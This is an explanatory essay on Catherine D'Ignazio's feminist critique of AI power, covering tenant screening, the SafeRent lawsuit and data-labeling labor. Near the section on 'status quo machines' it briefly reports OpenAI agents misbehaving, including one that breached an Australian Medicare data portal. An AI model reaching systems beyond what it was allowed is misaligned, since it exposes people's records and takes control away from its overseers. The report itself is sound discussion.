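# Catherine D'Ignazio on whom AI serves: power, labor and corporate control

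## Who D'Ignazio is and what she asks of AI

Catherine D'Ignazio is a scholar, designer and former software developer who studies who holds power over data and artificial intelligence (AI), and who is harmed by how others use them. She is Associate Professor of Urban Science and Planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she directs the Data + Feminism Lab. Her best-known book, *Data Feminism* (2020), written with Lauren Klein of Emory University, applies feminist thought to data science. Her second book, *Counting Feminicide* (2024), is about activists across the Americas who record gender-related killings of women. She argues that AI mostly serves the companies that own it, that it depends on work and data taken from people who have little say in it, and that those people should decide what gets built.

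She came to this criticism from working in the software business. She told The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology, that her father had left a doctorate in computer science to write children's books about computers, and that as a young woman she helped him teach schoolteachers to make web pages. During the first dot-com boom, a software company desperate for staff hired her and taught her the programming language Java. She ended up building project management software for Fortune 500 companies and asking herself "what am I doing with my life".

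After a first degree in international relations and years working in software, D'Ignazio left for art school. She earned a master's in fine art from the Maine College of Art and then a master's from the MIT Media Lab, where she brought databases, design and social justice together, according to *A Data Designer Driven to Collaborate with Communities*, a 2024 profile by the MIT Department of Urban Studies and Planning. In 2014 and 2018 she co-organized a hackathon called "Make the Breast Pump Not Suck", where hundreds of people worked on technology and policy for new mothers. She taught at the Rhode Island School of Design and in the journalism department of Emerson College, joined MIT in 2020 and won tenure in 2024. She still held the MIT post in autumn 2026, according to *Technofascism, Feminism and Democracy*, the Data + Feminism Lab's web page for an online course she helps run.

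### The who questions

In the Good Robot interview, from about 2021, D'Ignazio questioned the phrase "data science for good", which companies and universities like to use for certain projects. She asked whose good it meant, who is doing the good, and who has it done to them and "may not think it's very good". She and Klein call these "who questions", and they can be used to test any technology: who builds it, for whom, in whose interest, and who bears the harm.

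Suppose a school district hires a firm to predict which pupils will drop out, so that teachers can step in early. The who questions identify the people involved, whom the phrase "for good" leaves out. The firm designs the model and the district pays for it, while the pupils supply the records and live with the score. Nobody checked whether the pupils would have asked for something else, such as a later bus or a second math teacher.

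D'Ignazio attributes the lack of checking mostly to money. Collecting, storing and maintaining data is expensive, and so is hiring people who know how to use it. Whoever can pay therefore answers the who questions by default. That is usually a company, and "good" comes to mean what is good for the company. She went further and called corporate good "fundamentally in tension" with the good of communities, because companies answer to shareholders. The test can't establish a claim that broad. A product can make money and help the people who use it, and the answers to the who questions would include both facts. An investigator can use the questions to decide where to look for harm, but has to examine the case to find out whether there is any.

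She has applied the same test to different subjects. In the 2024 MIT profile, she asks "Innovation for whom? And by whom?" When asked about the public interest in *Databases for Community Power*, an undated MIT interview, she asked which public. The abstract of her April 2025 talk, *Data Feminism in Action* (Harvard Department of Statistics, 2025), includes the questions "AI for whom? In whose interest?" and another about whose values inform the work.

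Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) objected when D'Ignazio and Klein presented their work there soon after the Covid vaccines arrived. Klein described the episode in HASTAC's *2024 Collaborative Book Review* (2024), a joint interview with D'Ignazio for an academic network. The staff were angry because they had struggled to get the public to believe the data, and the two scholars were suggesting that they explain how much interpretation goes into it. Klein had no good answer at the time. She later replied that asking who produced the data can also build trust, since people have reason to believe figures collected and analyzed by trained epidemiologists. This is a fair reply, but it works only for readers who already trust epidemiologists.

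D'Ignazio and Klein also applied the test to their own work. They set targets for whom *Data Feminism* would cite, such as shares of women, trans authors and people from the Global South, and a research assistant counted the results. The numbers got worse after peer review because academic readers kept recommending established names that the two had deliberately left out. D'Ignazio told HASTAC that without counting they would not have known they had fallen short. She also found the exercise reductive, since it made each author stand for a category, and she was not sure she would do it again.

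### A theory of power and nine principles

These questions draw on intersectional feminism, which Black feminists in the United States developed. It holds that sexism cannot be understood apart from racism, class and other kinds of inequality, because they act together. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989, argued that for Black women, racism and sexism combine into something other than the sum of the two. This matters when testing software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. An audit by sex alone or by skin color alone would have obscured that result.

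Its other main idea is structural power. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) repeat the definition from their book: some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems everyone lives under, while other groups face disadvantages because nobody designed those systems with them in mind. No one has to intend this. That is why D'Ignazio told The Good Robot that racist and sexist technology is a "very logical outcome" of a racist and sexist society, and why she does not expect a mathematical formula to fix it. She thinks auditing algorithms can be one part of a larger change.

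Interviewers often ask her what makes this feminist and not just good data science. She answers that the difference is its focus on power. The book's first two principles aim to end oppression, which is not a goal of data science as most departments teach it. The 2024 paper reworks all seven of the book's principles for AI.

| Principle | What it asks of people who work with data | What the 2024 paper adds for AI |
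|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Find out who gains and who loses under present arrangements | Look at economic power, including who sets the research agenda |
| Challenge power | Act against unequal power, for instance with counterdata, which citizens collect when official records are missing or disputed | Regulate companies, organize workers, and keep room to reject AI |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question the division into two genders and other classifications that hold people down | Distrust software that claims to detect gender, emotion or criminality |
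| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Count what people know from living in their own bodies as knowledge | Listen to researchers like Buolamwini, who used her own face to expose faulty facial recognition |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine many perspectives and give priority to local, Indigenous and first-hand ones | Involve affected people before the design is settled |
| Consider context | Treat data as the product of unequal social relations | Document training data, and remember the field's military funding |
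| Make labor visible | Credit everyone whose work data depends on | Recognize the people who label data and moderate content |

The second principle is more demanding because a company would have to give something up to follow it, whereas it could document its training data without losing any power.

The artist Mimi Ọnụọha's *Library of Missing Datasets* is D'Ignazio's favored illustration of the first. It is a filing cabinet of empty folders, each labeled with something that nobody in authority counts, such as trans people killed or injured in hate crimes. A check for bias examines only the data that exist, so it would never reveal these gaps. One has to ask who should have collected the records and why they spent their money elsewhere.

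Klein and D'Ignazio proposed two further principles in 2024, though neither is worded as crisply as the first seven. The first concerns the environment. They argue that AI takes water and electricity much as it takes labor, and that the benefits go mainly to well-off users in the Global North while the South bears most of the damage. They cite the 5.6 billion gallons of water Google used in a year, a fifth more than the year before. That total covers the whole company, so it shows the scale of the industry better than how much water AI uses.

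The second is consent. People use AI to make pornographic fakes of women without their consent, and developers train models on family photos, artwork and journalism without asking the people who made them. Feminists have long thought about consent, mostly in connection with sexual violence, and Klein and D'Ignazio borrow a well-known formula that consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They also report the feminist criticism that such formulas are too individual. Because one person's consent can expose others, they would like a collective version. They leave open how a community would give or withdraw consent to a training set.

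### From biased data to economic power

Ana Hernando (2020) interviewed D'Ignazio for the magazine *Viento Sur* in the year *Data Feminism* came out. They discussed sexism, racism and classism in widely used algorithms, and the need to understand them technically to counter them. The book's authors later described it as concentrating on under-representation. Too few women and members of other minoritized groups worked in data science, chose the research questions or appeared in the data.

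D'Ignazio already included corporate profit in her explanation by the time of the Good Robot interview, where she discussed Google's firing of Timnit Gebru over a paper on the harms of language models (Google called it a resignation). Before the firing, she had thought that good people inside the industry might change it. The firing persuaded her that Google had chosen "profit over justice", although she found some hope in Google workers forming a union.

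With generative AI, D'Ignazio's argument moved from bias to control, though her evidence was still about bias. At a November 2023 webinar, which its nonprofit host summarized in Data-Pop Alliance's *Data Feminism in the AI Era*, the moderator showed pictures made with generative AI tools. A request for the president of a powerful country had produced Donald Trump in imperial surroundings, and a request for a house worker cleaning a house had produced a woman, often a sexualized one. A few pictures chosen by a moderator can't show how common such bias is, but D'Ignazio used them to explain that the tools learn from existing data and reproduce its slant. She said that she did not trust the people in charge of AI to correct it, and looked to journalists and civil society to hold them to account. She also brought up water under the existing principles of data feminism. Six months later, the environment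 was a candidate for a separate principle.

In their 2024 paper, Klein and D'Ignazio say that when they wrote the book, they did not yet have to contend with the "near-total 'capture'" of AI research and deployment by corporations. By this they mean that a few companies control which research gets done, what gets built and how others may use it. They argue that examining power must therefore "centrally involve examining economic power", because whoever owns the data and the computers decides which questions researchers can ask, which models they can train and whom the models will serve. Better representation in a dataset does not change who makes those decisions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the problem worse because training one from scratch takes resources that no neighborhood group has.

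The paper supports the strong term "near-total" more with a citation to the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker than with any measurement. It also describes exceptions, including BLOOM, a large language model that researchers trained openly and collaboratively, and a speech-to-text system that an Indigenous-led group in New Zealand was training to help revive the Māori language. The capture is therefore incomplete, and Klein and D'Ignazio would presumably agree, since they present such projects as models to follow.

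### What she would refuse

D'Ignazio does not oppose AI as such. She told HASTAC in May 2024 that in their 2020 book she and Klein had wanted to refashion data practices that were failing people, and that their approach was "not a full-on refusal" of data or AI. The 2024 paper keeps that aim. It calls for AI projects that serve justice and for the freedom to turn AI down, and it tells researchers to ask at the start whether a technical intervention is appropriate at all. In the MIT interview, she said that even technology built for the military can serve justice, because political struggle shapes what becomes of it.

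That hope is in some tension with another claim in the 2024 paper, that predictive and generative AI are "status quo machines". Klein and D'Ignazio argue this because the models learn from a past full of inequality and because they favor the most probable output over the unusual one. The second reason is weaker, since developers can change how a model selects its words and can retrain it to behave differently. Klein and D'Ignazio respond to the problem with an idea from the media scholar Wendy Chun, who compares such models to climate forecasts. A forecast of a bad future can be a reason to prevent it, and biased output can likewise show where to intervene.

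Her tone has hardened since. In 2025 her Harvard talk still contrasted participatory AI, in which the people affected share in the decisions, with AI that serves corporations and governments. By February 2026 she was speaking at MIT about "technofascism", her term for large technology firms, right-wing billionaires and tech culture colluding with authoritarian politics. She treated the definition as unfinished, according to *Women's and Gender Studies researchers work to hold AI accountable* (2026) in The Tech, a student newspaper. The following month she gave a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, announced in the Studio for Creative Inquiry's *Carol Brown Lecture* (2026) as "AI and Feminist Worldmaking in Technofascist Times". Her next book, *10 Ways to Stop Technofascism*, is due from MIT Press in 2027, and the Data + Feminism Lab describes it as a manual for abolishing Big Tech and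 refusing "AI-fueled authoritarian violence".

Abolition goes well beyond what she favored in 2021, when she put her faith in regulation and in pressure from activists and employees. Until the book comes out, it is unclear whether she means breaking up the companies, taking them into public ownership or something else. She objects to the owners and to certain uses, but she still wants people to build AI. At the same February event she said that "none of this is inevitable" and that she would like to see small models for particular tasks, planned in open discussion with the people who will use them and worth building even if they never turn a profit.

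The Tech also asked Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about D'Ignazio's term "technofascism". Cohn accepted that technology helps the US government exercise power, and she shares D'Ignazio's suspicion of talk about inevitability. But she worried that a word with "techno" in it could blind people to "plain, old-fashioned authoritarianism", and that anyone who thinks technology alone created the present moment will look for solutions in the wrong place. This is a serious objection to the word, but less so to D'Ignazio's definition, which already includes politicians and billionaires. D'Ignazio seems to regard the matter as open, since one of the guiding questions of her online course, which runs from September 2026 to May 2027, is whether "technofascism" is an apt term.

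## Tenant screening and the case against corporate control

Klein and D'Ignazio use tenant screening as an example of AI that serves whoever pays for it. Landlords in the United States almost always check applicants before signing a lease, and many buy the check from a screening company, according to *Digital Denials*, a report by the National Consumer Law Center. The company gathers an applicant's records and often condenses them into a score or a recommendation to accept or decline, which is sometimes all the landlord receives.

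### How a court record becomes a score

Screening services use eviction records, arrest records and credit scores to predict whether an applicant will pay the rent. Klein and D'Ignazio object that these records are of poor quality, because courts don't publish them in a standard format and companies scrape them as best they can. They also object that the records come from a housing market with a long history of racial inequality. A score based on accurate records can still reflect that inequality.

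They cite Wonyoung So, a researcher from D'Ignazio's department at MIT. In *Which Information Matters*, So (2022) explains how an eviction record can mislead. A landlord starts an eviction by filing a case in court, often just to make a tenant pay late rent, and many cases end in a payment or a dismissal. In Washington, DC, only 5.5% of the eviction cases that landlords filed in 2018 ended in eviction. Data brokers copy the filings anyway and sell them to screening companies. One sample report that So collected listed a dollar amount but not whether the landlord had asked for it or a judge had ordered it. Arrest records can mislead too, since fewer than a fifth of New York's felony arrests in 2019 led to a final conviction. Evictions disproportionately affect Black women, and criminal records disproportionately affect Black and Hispanic men, so a company can leave race out of its formula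 and still produce scores that differ by race.

So also tested what landlords do with such reports. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, he recruited 209 people who said they were landlords, and he asked each to judge 25 invented applicants. All the applicants had fair credit, and none had a name. So reports his results as odds, which convert into these acceptance rates for applicants with an eviction record:

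| What the landlord saw | Filing with no eviction order | Eviction order |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 74% | 73% |
| Full details, no score | 74% | 68% |
| A risk score, with details behind a link | 65% | 42% |

Landlords who could see that an eviction case had been dismissed or settled accepted the applicant no more often than landlords who knew only that a record existed. From this, So concludes that landlords confuse filings with evictions. Their written comments support this, since in about half of those he analyzed, landlords rejected any eviction record.

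He also finds "automation bias", the habit of following a computer's verdict over other evidence. The table allows a more favorable reading. He set the scores himself, using federal guidance, and gave an eviction order a worse score than a mere filing. Landlords who saw the scores distinguished between the two far better than landlords who saw only the details. Commercial scores may be set much less carefully. The sample also consisted mostly of small landlords, and because the applicants were not assigned a race, the experiment could not measure racial bias. So's argument about racial bias therefore depends on other research into who gets evicted and arrested.

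### What each side can find out

Klein and D'Ignazio write that landlords can learn almost everything about their tenants, while tenants can learn very little about their landlords. They attribute this imbalance to both power and profit. Landlords will pay for information about applicants, so companies sell it to them. Tenants have less to spend and need the information only when they move.

*Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a TechEquity survey that So helped design, gives some idea of the gap. It covered over 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California. Only 3% of the renters could name the company that had screened them, while 76% named their landlord or property manager. But many landlords lacked information too. Some 38% received a score or recommendation without the underlying records, and 37% said they followed the company's advice without further judgment. The imbalance therefore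 also involves the screening company, which Klein and D'Ignazio leave out of this passage and which alone knows the formula. TechEquity, an advocacy group, acknowledges that its survey does not establish that automated screening causes racial disparities.

Klein and D'Ignazio want systems that serve "tenant power" instead, for example by showing a landlord's history of unfair evictions and neglected repairs. Such a tool could start with the same court records, sort them by landlord, and add housing inspectors' findings. An applicant might then learn that a landlord takes a third of a building's tenants to court every year. The records would still be flawed evidence, since a filing proves neither that the landlord acted unfairly nor that the tenant failed to pay. The tool would also do little for someone with nowhere else to rent, but it would be more useful to a tenants' association bargaining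 over repairs.

In *How Tenant Screening Processes Influence Biased Rental Housing Exclusion*, from the MIT Department of Urban Studies and Planning, So proposes that courts seal or expunge eviction data as soon as a landlord files, and that the federal government eventually run an eviction database with strict limits on access. Sealing would keep the records from screening companies, but it would also hide landlords' eviction habits from tenants unless courts concealed only the tenants' names.

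### The SafeRent case and the law in 2026

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021 and learned by email that a "third-party service" had turned her down. She sent references showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it took no appeals and could not override the screening, as ABC News reported in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. She eventually found an apartment that cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area.

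Louis sued SafeRent Solutions, the company behind the score, in May 2022, along with another renter and a community agency. Their lawyers summarize the complaint in Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. The score ignored vouchers, although public housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. It did count credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. In October 2021 the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers.

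SafeRent argued that it only supplied a score and left the decision to landlords. In July 2023, the judge let the fair housing claims proceed because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied on the score alone. The parties then settled for $2.275 million, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not supply a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). An outside expert whom the plaintiffs accept must validate any new score. The settlement did little for applicants with poor credit and no voucher. SafeRent admitted no fault, and because the case settled, no court decided whether its scores were discriminatory.

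The suit depended on "disparate impact", a doctrine that lets people challenge a neutral-looking policy if it disproportionately harms a protected group without enough justification. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* lists credit screening among the doctrine's uses. The doctrine suits cases against software because plaintiffs don't have to prove that a programmer meant to discriminate. But they do need statistics tying the policy to the disparity, and screening companies keep their formulas secret.

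The federal government is now abandoning the disparate impact doctrine. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to delete all its rules on it. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), warns landlords that court precedent still exposes them to liability. EPIC, a privacy group, told HUD that the change would remove an important source of guidance as landlords are adopting screening algorithms.

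Some states are moving the other way. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) welcomed a September announcement by fourteen attorneys general that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing. California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state increase its own fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026).

It has also become harder to know how much discrimination there is. HUD and the Department of Justice refused to share their complaint data for NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the first refusal since the series began in 1996. Using the Justice Department's public website and its own members' records, NFHA counted 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001. NFHA warns against reading the drop as progress, because threats to local groups' funding had forced some to close temporarily and most to cut services. The HUD figures belong in Mimi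 Ọnụọha's cabinet of missing datasets, but they are missing because the government withheld them, not because a company decided that collecting them was unprofitable.

### From shareholders to control

The housing example fits a general argument D'Ignazio made on The Good Robot. She said that data and staff are expensive, so companies end up answering the who questions by default, and that companies are accountable to shareholders. Shareholders measure success in profit, she said, and profit "is always going to be on the side of status quo". She granted that business scholars might know of better models and that the industry has good people in it. But she thought the problem was "almost unrectifiable", so she looked to government to rein companies in.

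D'Ignazio cites Timnit Gebru's exit from Google, which Gebru calls a firing and Google calls a resignation, as evidence that good people are not enough to prevent harm. D'Ignazio concludes that who does the work affects whether it does harm, and that the company chooses who does it. One disputed departure is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it does illustrate how little protection an internal critic has. On either account, Google set the terms on which Gebru could stay.

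D'Ignazio does not give enough support for her step from profit to harm. Companies also need customers, and they usually lose them by selling bad products. That does not protect tenants from bad screening products, because the landlord buys the product and the tenant lives with the result. Even so, profit does not fully explain the SafeRent case. A voucher is close to guaranteed rent, so a landlord who cared only about money should have wanted a score that counted it. The case does show that neither the buyer nor the seller had to answer to Louis. Her claim of a fundamental tension between corporate and community good fits a product that one party buys to use on another better than it fits a chatbot, whose user can stop paying.

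TechEquity counts as many as 2,000 companies that sell tenant screening, and making a score from court and credit records doesn't require a giant data center. Tenant screening is therefore not an example of corporate capture by a few companies either, but competition among the sellers has not given tenants a say.

The case for capture is much stronger for the largest AI models. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, a Fortune article from October 2026, puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. No university or tenants' association can spend on that scale. Owners are also taking a growing share of income. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year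 below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). This does not show that AI caused the decline, but who owns AI matters more if owners receive more of the gains from growth.

### Whether benefits answer the complaint

More than a billion people use AI, many of them clearly benefit, and some of the benefits can be measured. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported that its diagnostic system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials solved 36%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system solved 80% and the physicians 47%. Simulated patients are easier to manage than real ones, but a company pursuing profit has built something that could save lives, which counts against the view that corporate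 and public good always conflict.

AI's benefits are less awkward for a critic whose complaint is about control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the question is not whether ChatGPT is useful but whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. A patient can benefit from a diagnosis and still have no say over its price or what happens to her medical records. D'Ignazio objects to corporate control and also argues that companies' interests oppose everyone else's. The benefits count heavily against her claim about interests but hardly weaken her objection to control.

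Cheap models with downloadable weights weaken the second. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run and adapt the model. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American startups and large companies were adopting such models from China because they are cheap and easy to customize. A tenants' association still can't train a large language model from scratch, but it could adapt a finished one to read leases and court filings without asking the developer. But the developer has already chosen the training data and can decide not to release the next version.

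### Government as remedy and as culprit

D'Ignazio told The Good Robot that regulation should be "proactive, not reactive", but the 2024 paper condemns governments' own uses of AI. It cites technology that Google developed to make drone strikes more accurate and sold to the US government, Amazon's cloud storage for US immigration enforcement, and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. If governments are among the worst users of AI, it is unclear why they should be trusted to restrain the others.

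Klein and D'Ignazio welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, which called for testing systems before use, but added the caveat "for as long as it remains in effect". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Justice Department supported Louis's side in the SafeRent case in 2023, but in December 2025 it removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law covering recipients of federal money, as the National Apartment Association notes in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

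Her position can still hold, because "government" is many institutions. A court allowed the SafeRent case to proceed, and states are now trying to replace federal enforcement. A right that tenants can enforce themselves in court is more durable than an executive order that the next president can cancel. D'Ignazio also never expected officials to act unprompted, and in the interview she quoted Frederick Douglass's line that power concedes nothing without a demand. She has not worked out which powers she would give to a government she distrusts. A law requiring screening companies to show applicants their scores would give officials little new power, but a public agency with its own database of tenants would need much closer oversight.

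### Two claims that have aged differently

Klein and D'Ignazio's description of AI models as "status quo machines" combines a claim about social bias with a claim about novelty. Tenant screening supports the claim about bias. A past eviction filing lowers a tenant's screening score, and the low score keeps her out of good housing. Since nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have paid their rent, mistaken rejections do not correct themselves.

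The second claim, that the models reproduce what already exists, is wrong as a general statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the six months to early December. Mathematics differs from housing, though, because a computer can confirm that a strange idea in a proof works, while tenant screening has no comparable test for an unusual applicant.

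The 2024 paper also contrasts people in power, who warn of "future hypothetical harm" such as AI robots developing nuclear weapons, with researchers, many of them women, queer people or people of color, who document harm happening now. Klein and D'Ignazio have a fair complaint about who gets heard. Teams led by Black women found misogynistic and racist material in LAION, a large collection of images and text for training AI, but its makers took note only after white researchers at Stanford had repeated the work. However, the identity of the people warning about a danger is little evidence of whether that danger is real.

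Some of the dangers filed under "alignment", the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, are no longer hypothetical. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In June one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is a long way from robots with nuclear weapons and doesn't prove the worst predictions right, but it makes the division between the two camps hard to maintain, because the who questions apply to a runaway agent as well as to a rental score. An American company built the agent,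 Australians bore the risk, and their government did not hear about the breach until September.

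## The hidden work of labeling data, and an experiment in doing it differently

D'Ignazio also writes about the people who prepare the data that AI systems learn from. She and her co-authors argue that AI companies depend on this work, pay badly for it and hide it. In 2024 and 2025 she helped run an experiment in labeling data differently.

### Why AI needs labels

A label is a judgment that a person attaches to an example, and researchers call this work annotation. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a small team defines a task, writes a list of categories and passes both to workers, who apply the categories but have no say in them.

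Developers use labels to train, tune and test AI systems. A program that detects hate speech learns from passages that people have marked as hateful or harmless. A chatbot first learns to write from enormous amounts of unlabeled text. To tune it, developers have people compare its answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly on that model. People also rate the output of finished systems to test them.

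Companies buy much of this work from outside firms. In June 2025 OpenAI was ending its business with one of them, Scale AI, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in it. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs.

### A hierarchy of jobs and countries

In their book, Klein and D'Ignazio observed that data science has a professional hierarchy, with degree-holding data scientists at the top and annotators and content moderators, who check what users post, at the bottom. The hierarchy also follows gender, race and colonial history, with the well-paid jobs in the Global North and the worst-paid in the Global South. In their 2024 paper, they say that AI has hardened this hierarchy because it takes so much money and computing power. They add, citing the researcher Julian Posada, that companies seek out workers in countries in crisis.

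They also think the low status of labeling makes AI worse. Careless work on data early in a project can cause bigger failures later, so a company that treats labeling as unskilled may build lower-quality systems. Even a profit-seeking company therefore has some reason to treat labelers better.

*Data Feminism* (2020) looks at gender through care work, such as nursing or looking after children. The economist Nancy Folbre defined care work as work people do out of compassion or responsibility. Most paid care workers are women and people of color, and many earn less than they would in other fields, which the book attributes to the fact that they care. The book also discusses emotional labor, the effort of managing one's own feelings or someone else's on the job, which employers rarely count as work.

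### The Kenyan workers behind ChatGPT's filter

Klein and D'Ignazio's main example is a group of workers in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) reported on them in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on text scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. The training text was too large to clean by hand, so OpenAI decided to build a detector for such language. In November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya. Some passages described child abuse, murder or torture in detail. About three dozen workers labeled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The detector was trained on their labels,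 and OpenAI built it into ChatGPT to catch offensive text before users saw it.

Klein and D'Ignazio write that the Kenyans screened ChatGPT's responses "in real-time", which is wrong. The workers delivered their last batch in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and software did the screening. The mistake doesn't affect the complaint about pay and conditions, on which the workers and Sama gave different accounts.

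| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about bestiality that took place in front of a child. Sama paid for this emotional labor with a bonus of about $70 a month for working with explicit content.

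OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the fee also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that pay and counseling were Sama's responsibility. SafeRent had used a similar defense, saying that landlords made the decisions. In both cases, the company with the most influence over the terms said someone else was responsible for the outcome.

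Whether the pay was low depends partly on the comparison. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, slightly more than the lowest-paid labelers took home, although the labelers' figure is after tax. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, compare the labelers with US contractors, who earned $15 an hour for similar work on ChatGPT. They reject the idea that $2 is fair in a poorer country and say that pay should reflect the work and the value it creates. Prices in Nairobi are lower, so equal dollar wages would not mean equal living standards. But OpenAI could easily have paid more. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50. Doubling everyone's take-home pay would have cost at most about $32,000 before tax, assuming every worker earned $2 an hour. By January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation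 of $29 billion.

The case supports the claims about job and country well. It provides little evidence about gender, since Perrigo does not report how many of the labelers were women.

### What happened to the jobs

Sama canceled its OpenAI work in February 2022. Sama said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories, and OpenAI called the request a miscommunication. Workers said their managers told them the reason was a TIME investigation into Sama's treatment of Facebook moderators. Three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive told colleagues it would wind down the OpenAI work. Most of the labelers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

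In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and labeling text, cutting about 200 jobs, and concentrate on images and video. It kept working for Meta. Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan worker on Sama's night shift, which helped train Meta's AI, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Meta's tracking system recorded even her bathroom breaks. Meta then ended the contract, and in April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

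Meanwhile, former Facebook moderators, a different group from the ChatGPT labelers, were suing Meta and Sama in Kenya. They allege human trafficking and unfair dismissal and want more than $1.6 billion (HapaKenya, 2026). In November, Sama told its creditors that it was closing and liquidating its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

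Sama had presented itself as an ethical employer that lifted people out of poverty. It once said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, but Vota (2026) questions that claim in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Whatever the true figure, the jobs mattered to the workers, who had no control over whether a client stayed.

### An experiment with activists and journalists

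In a 2026 study, Yujia Gao and five colleagues tried to give labelers more control. Those colleagues were D'Ignazio, Isadora Cruxên, Helena Suárez Val, Alessandra Jungs de Almeida and Harini Suresh, who had already worked together for five years with activists who record feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls.

Newspapers often report these killings badly, blaming the victim, excusing the killer or treating each case as an isolated tragedy. The researchers wanted to know whether technology, perhaps including AI, could help journalists do better. They needed a set of labeled articles to test this, so they invited people who knew the subject to create one. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part.

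| Stage | Date | Participants | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese | December 2024 | 50 | None |
| Spanish workshop | May 2025 | 31 | $60, or $100 for leading a small group |
| English workshop | July 2025 | 14 | The same |
| Labeling alone | After the workshops, until October 2025 | 28 from the two later workshops | $40, plus $50 to $150 for five or more articles |

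The researchers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices from published guidelines. Bad practices included blaming the victim and quoting a neighbor who calls the killer a good father. Giving statistics or a hotline number counted as good practice. At the workshops, small groups read articles, labeled them and discussed their choices. The first workshop ended with a tribute to the victims and a breathing exercise. People who later labeled alone had a group chat and a weekly video call, where some discussed articles and others talked about their own lives. Sama's workers had said they struggled to fit counseling around their targets.

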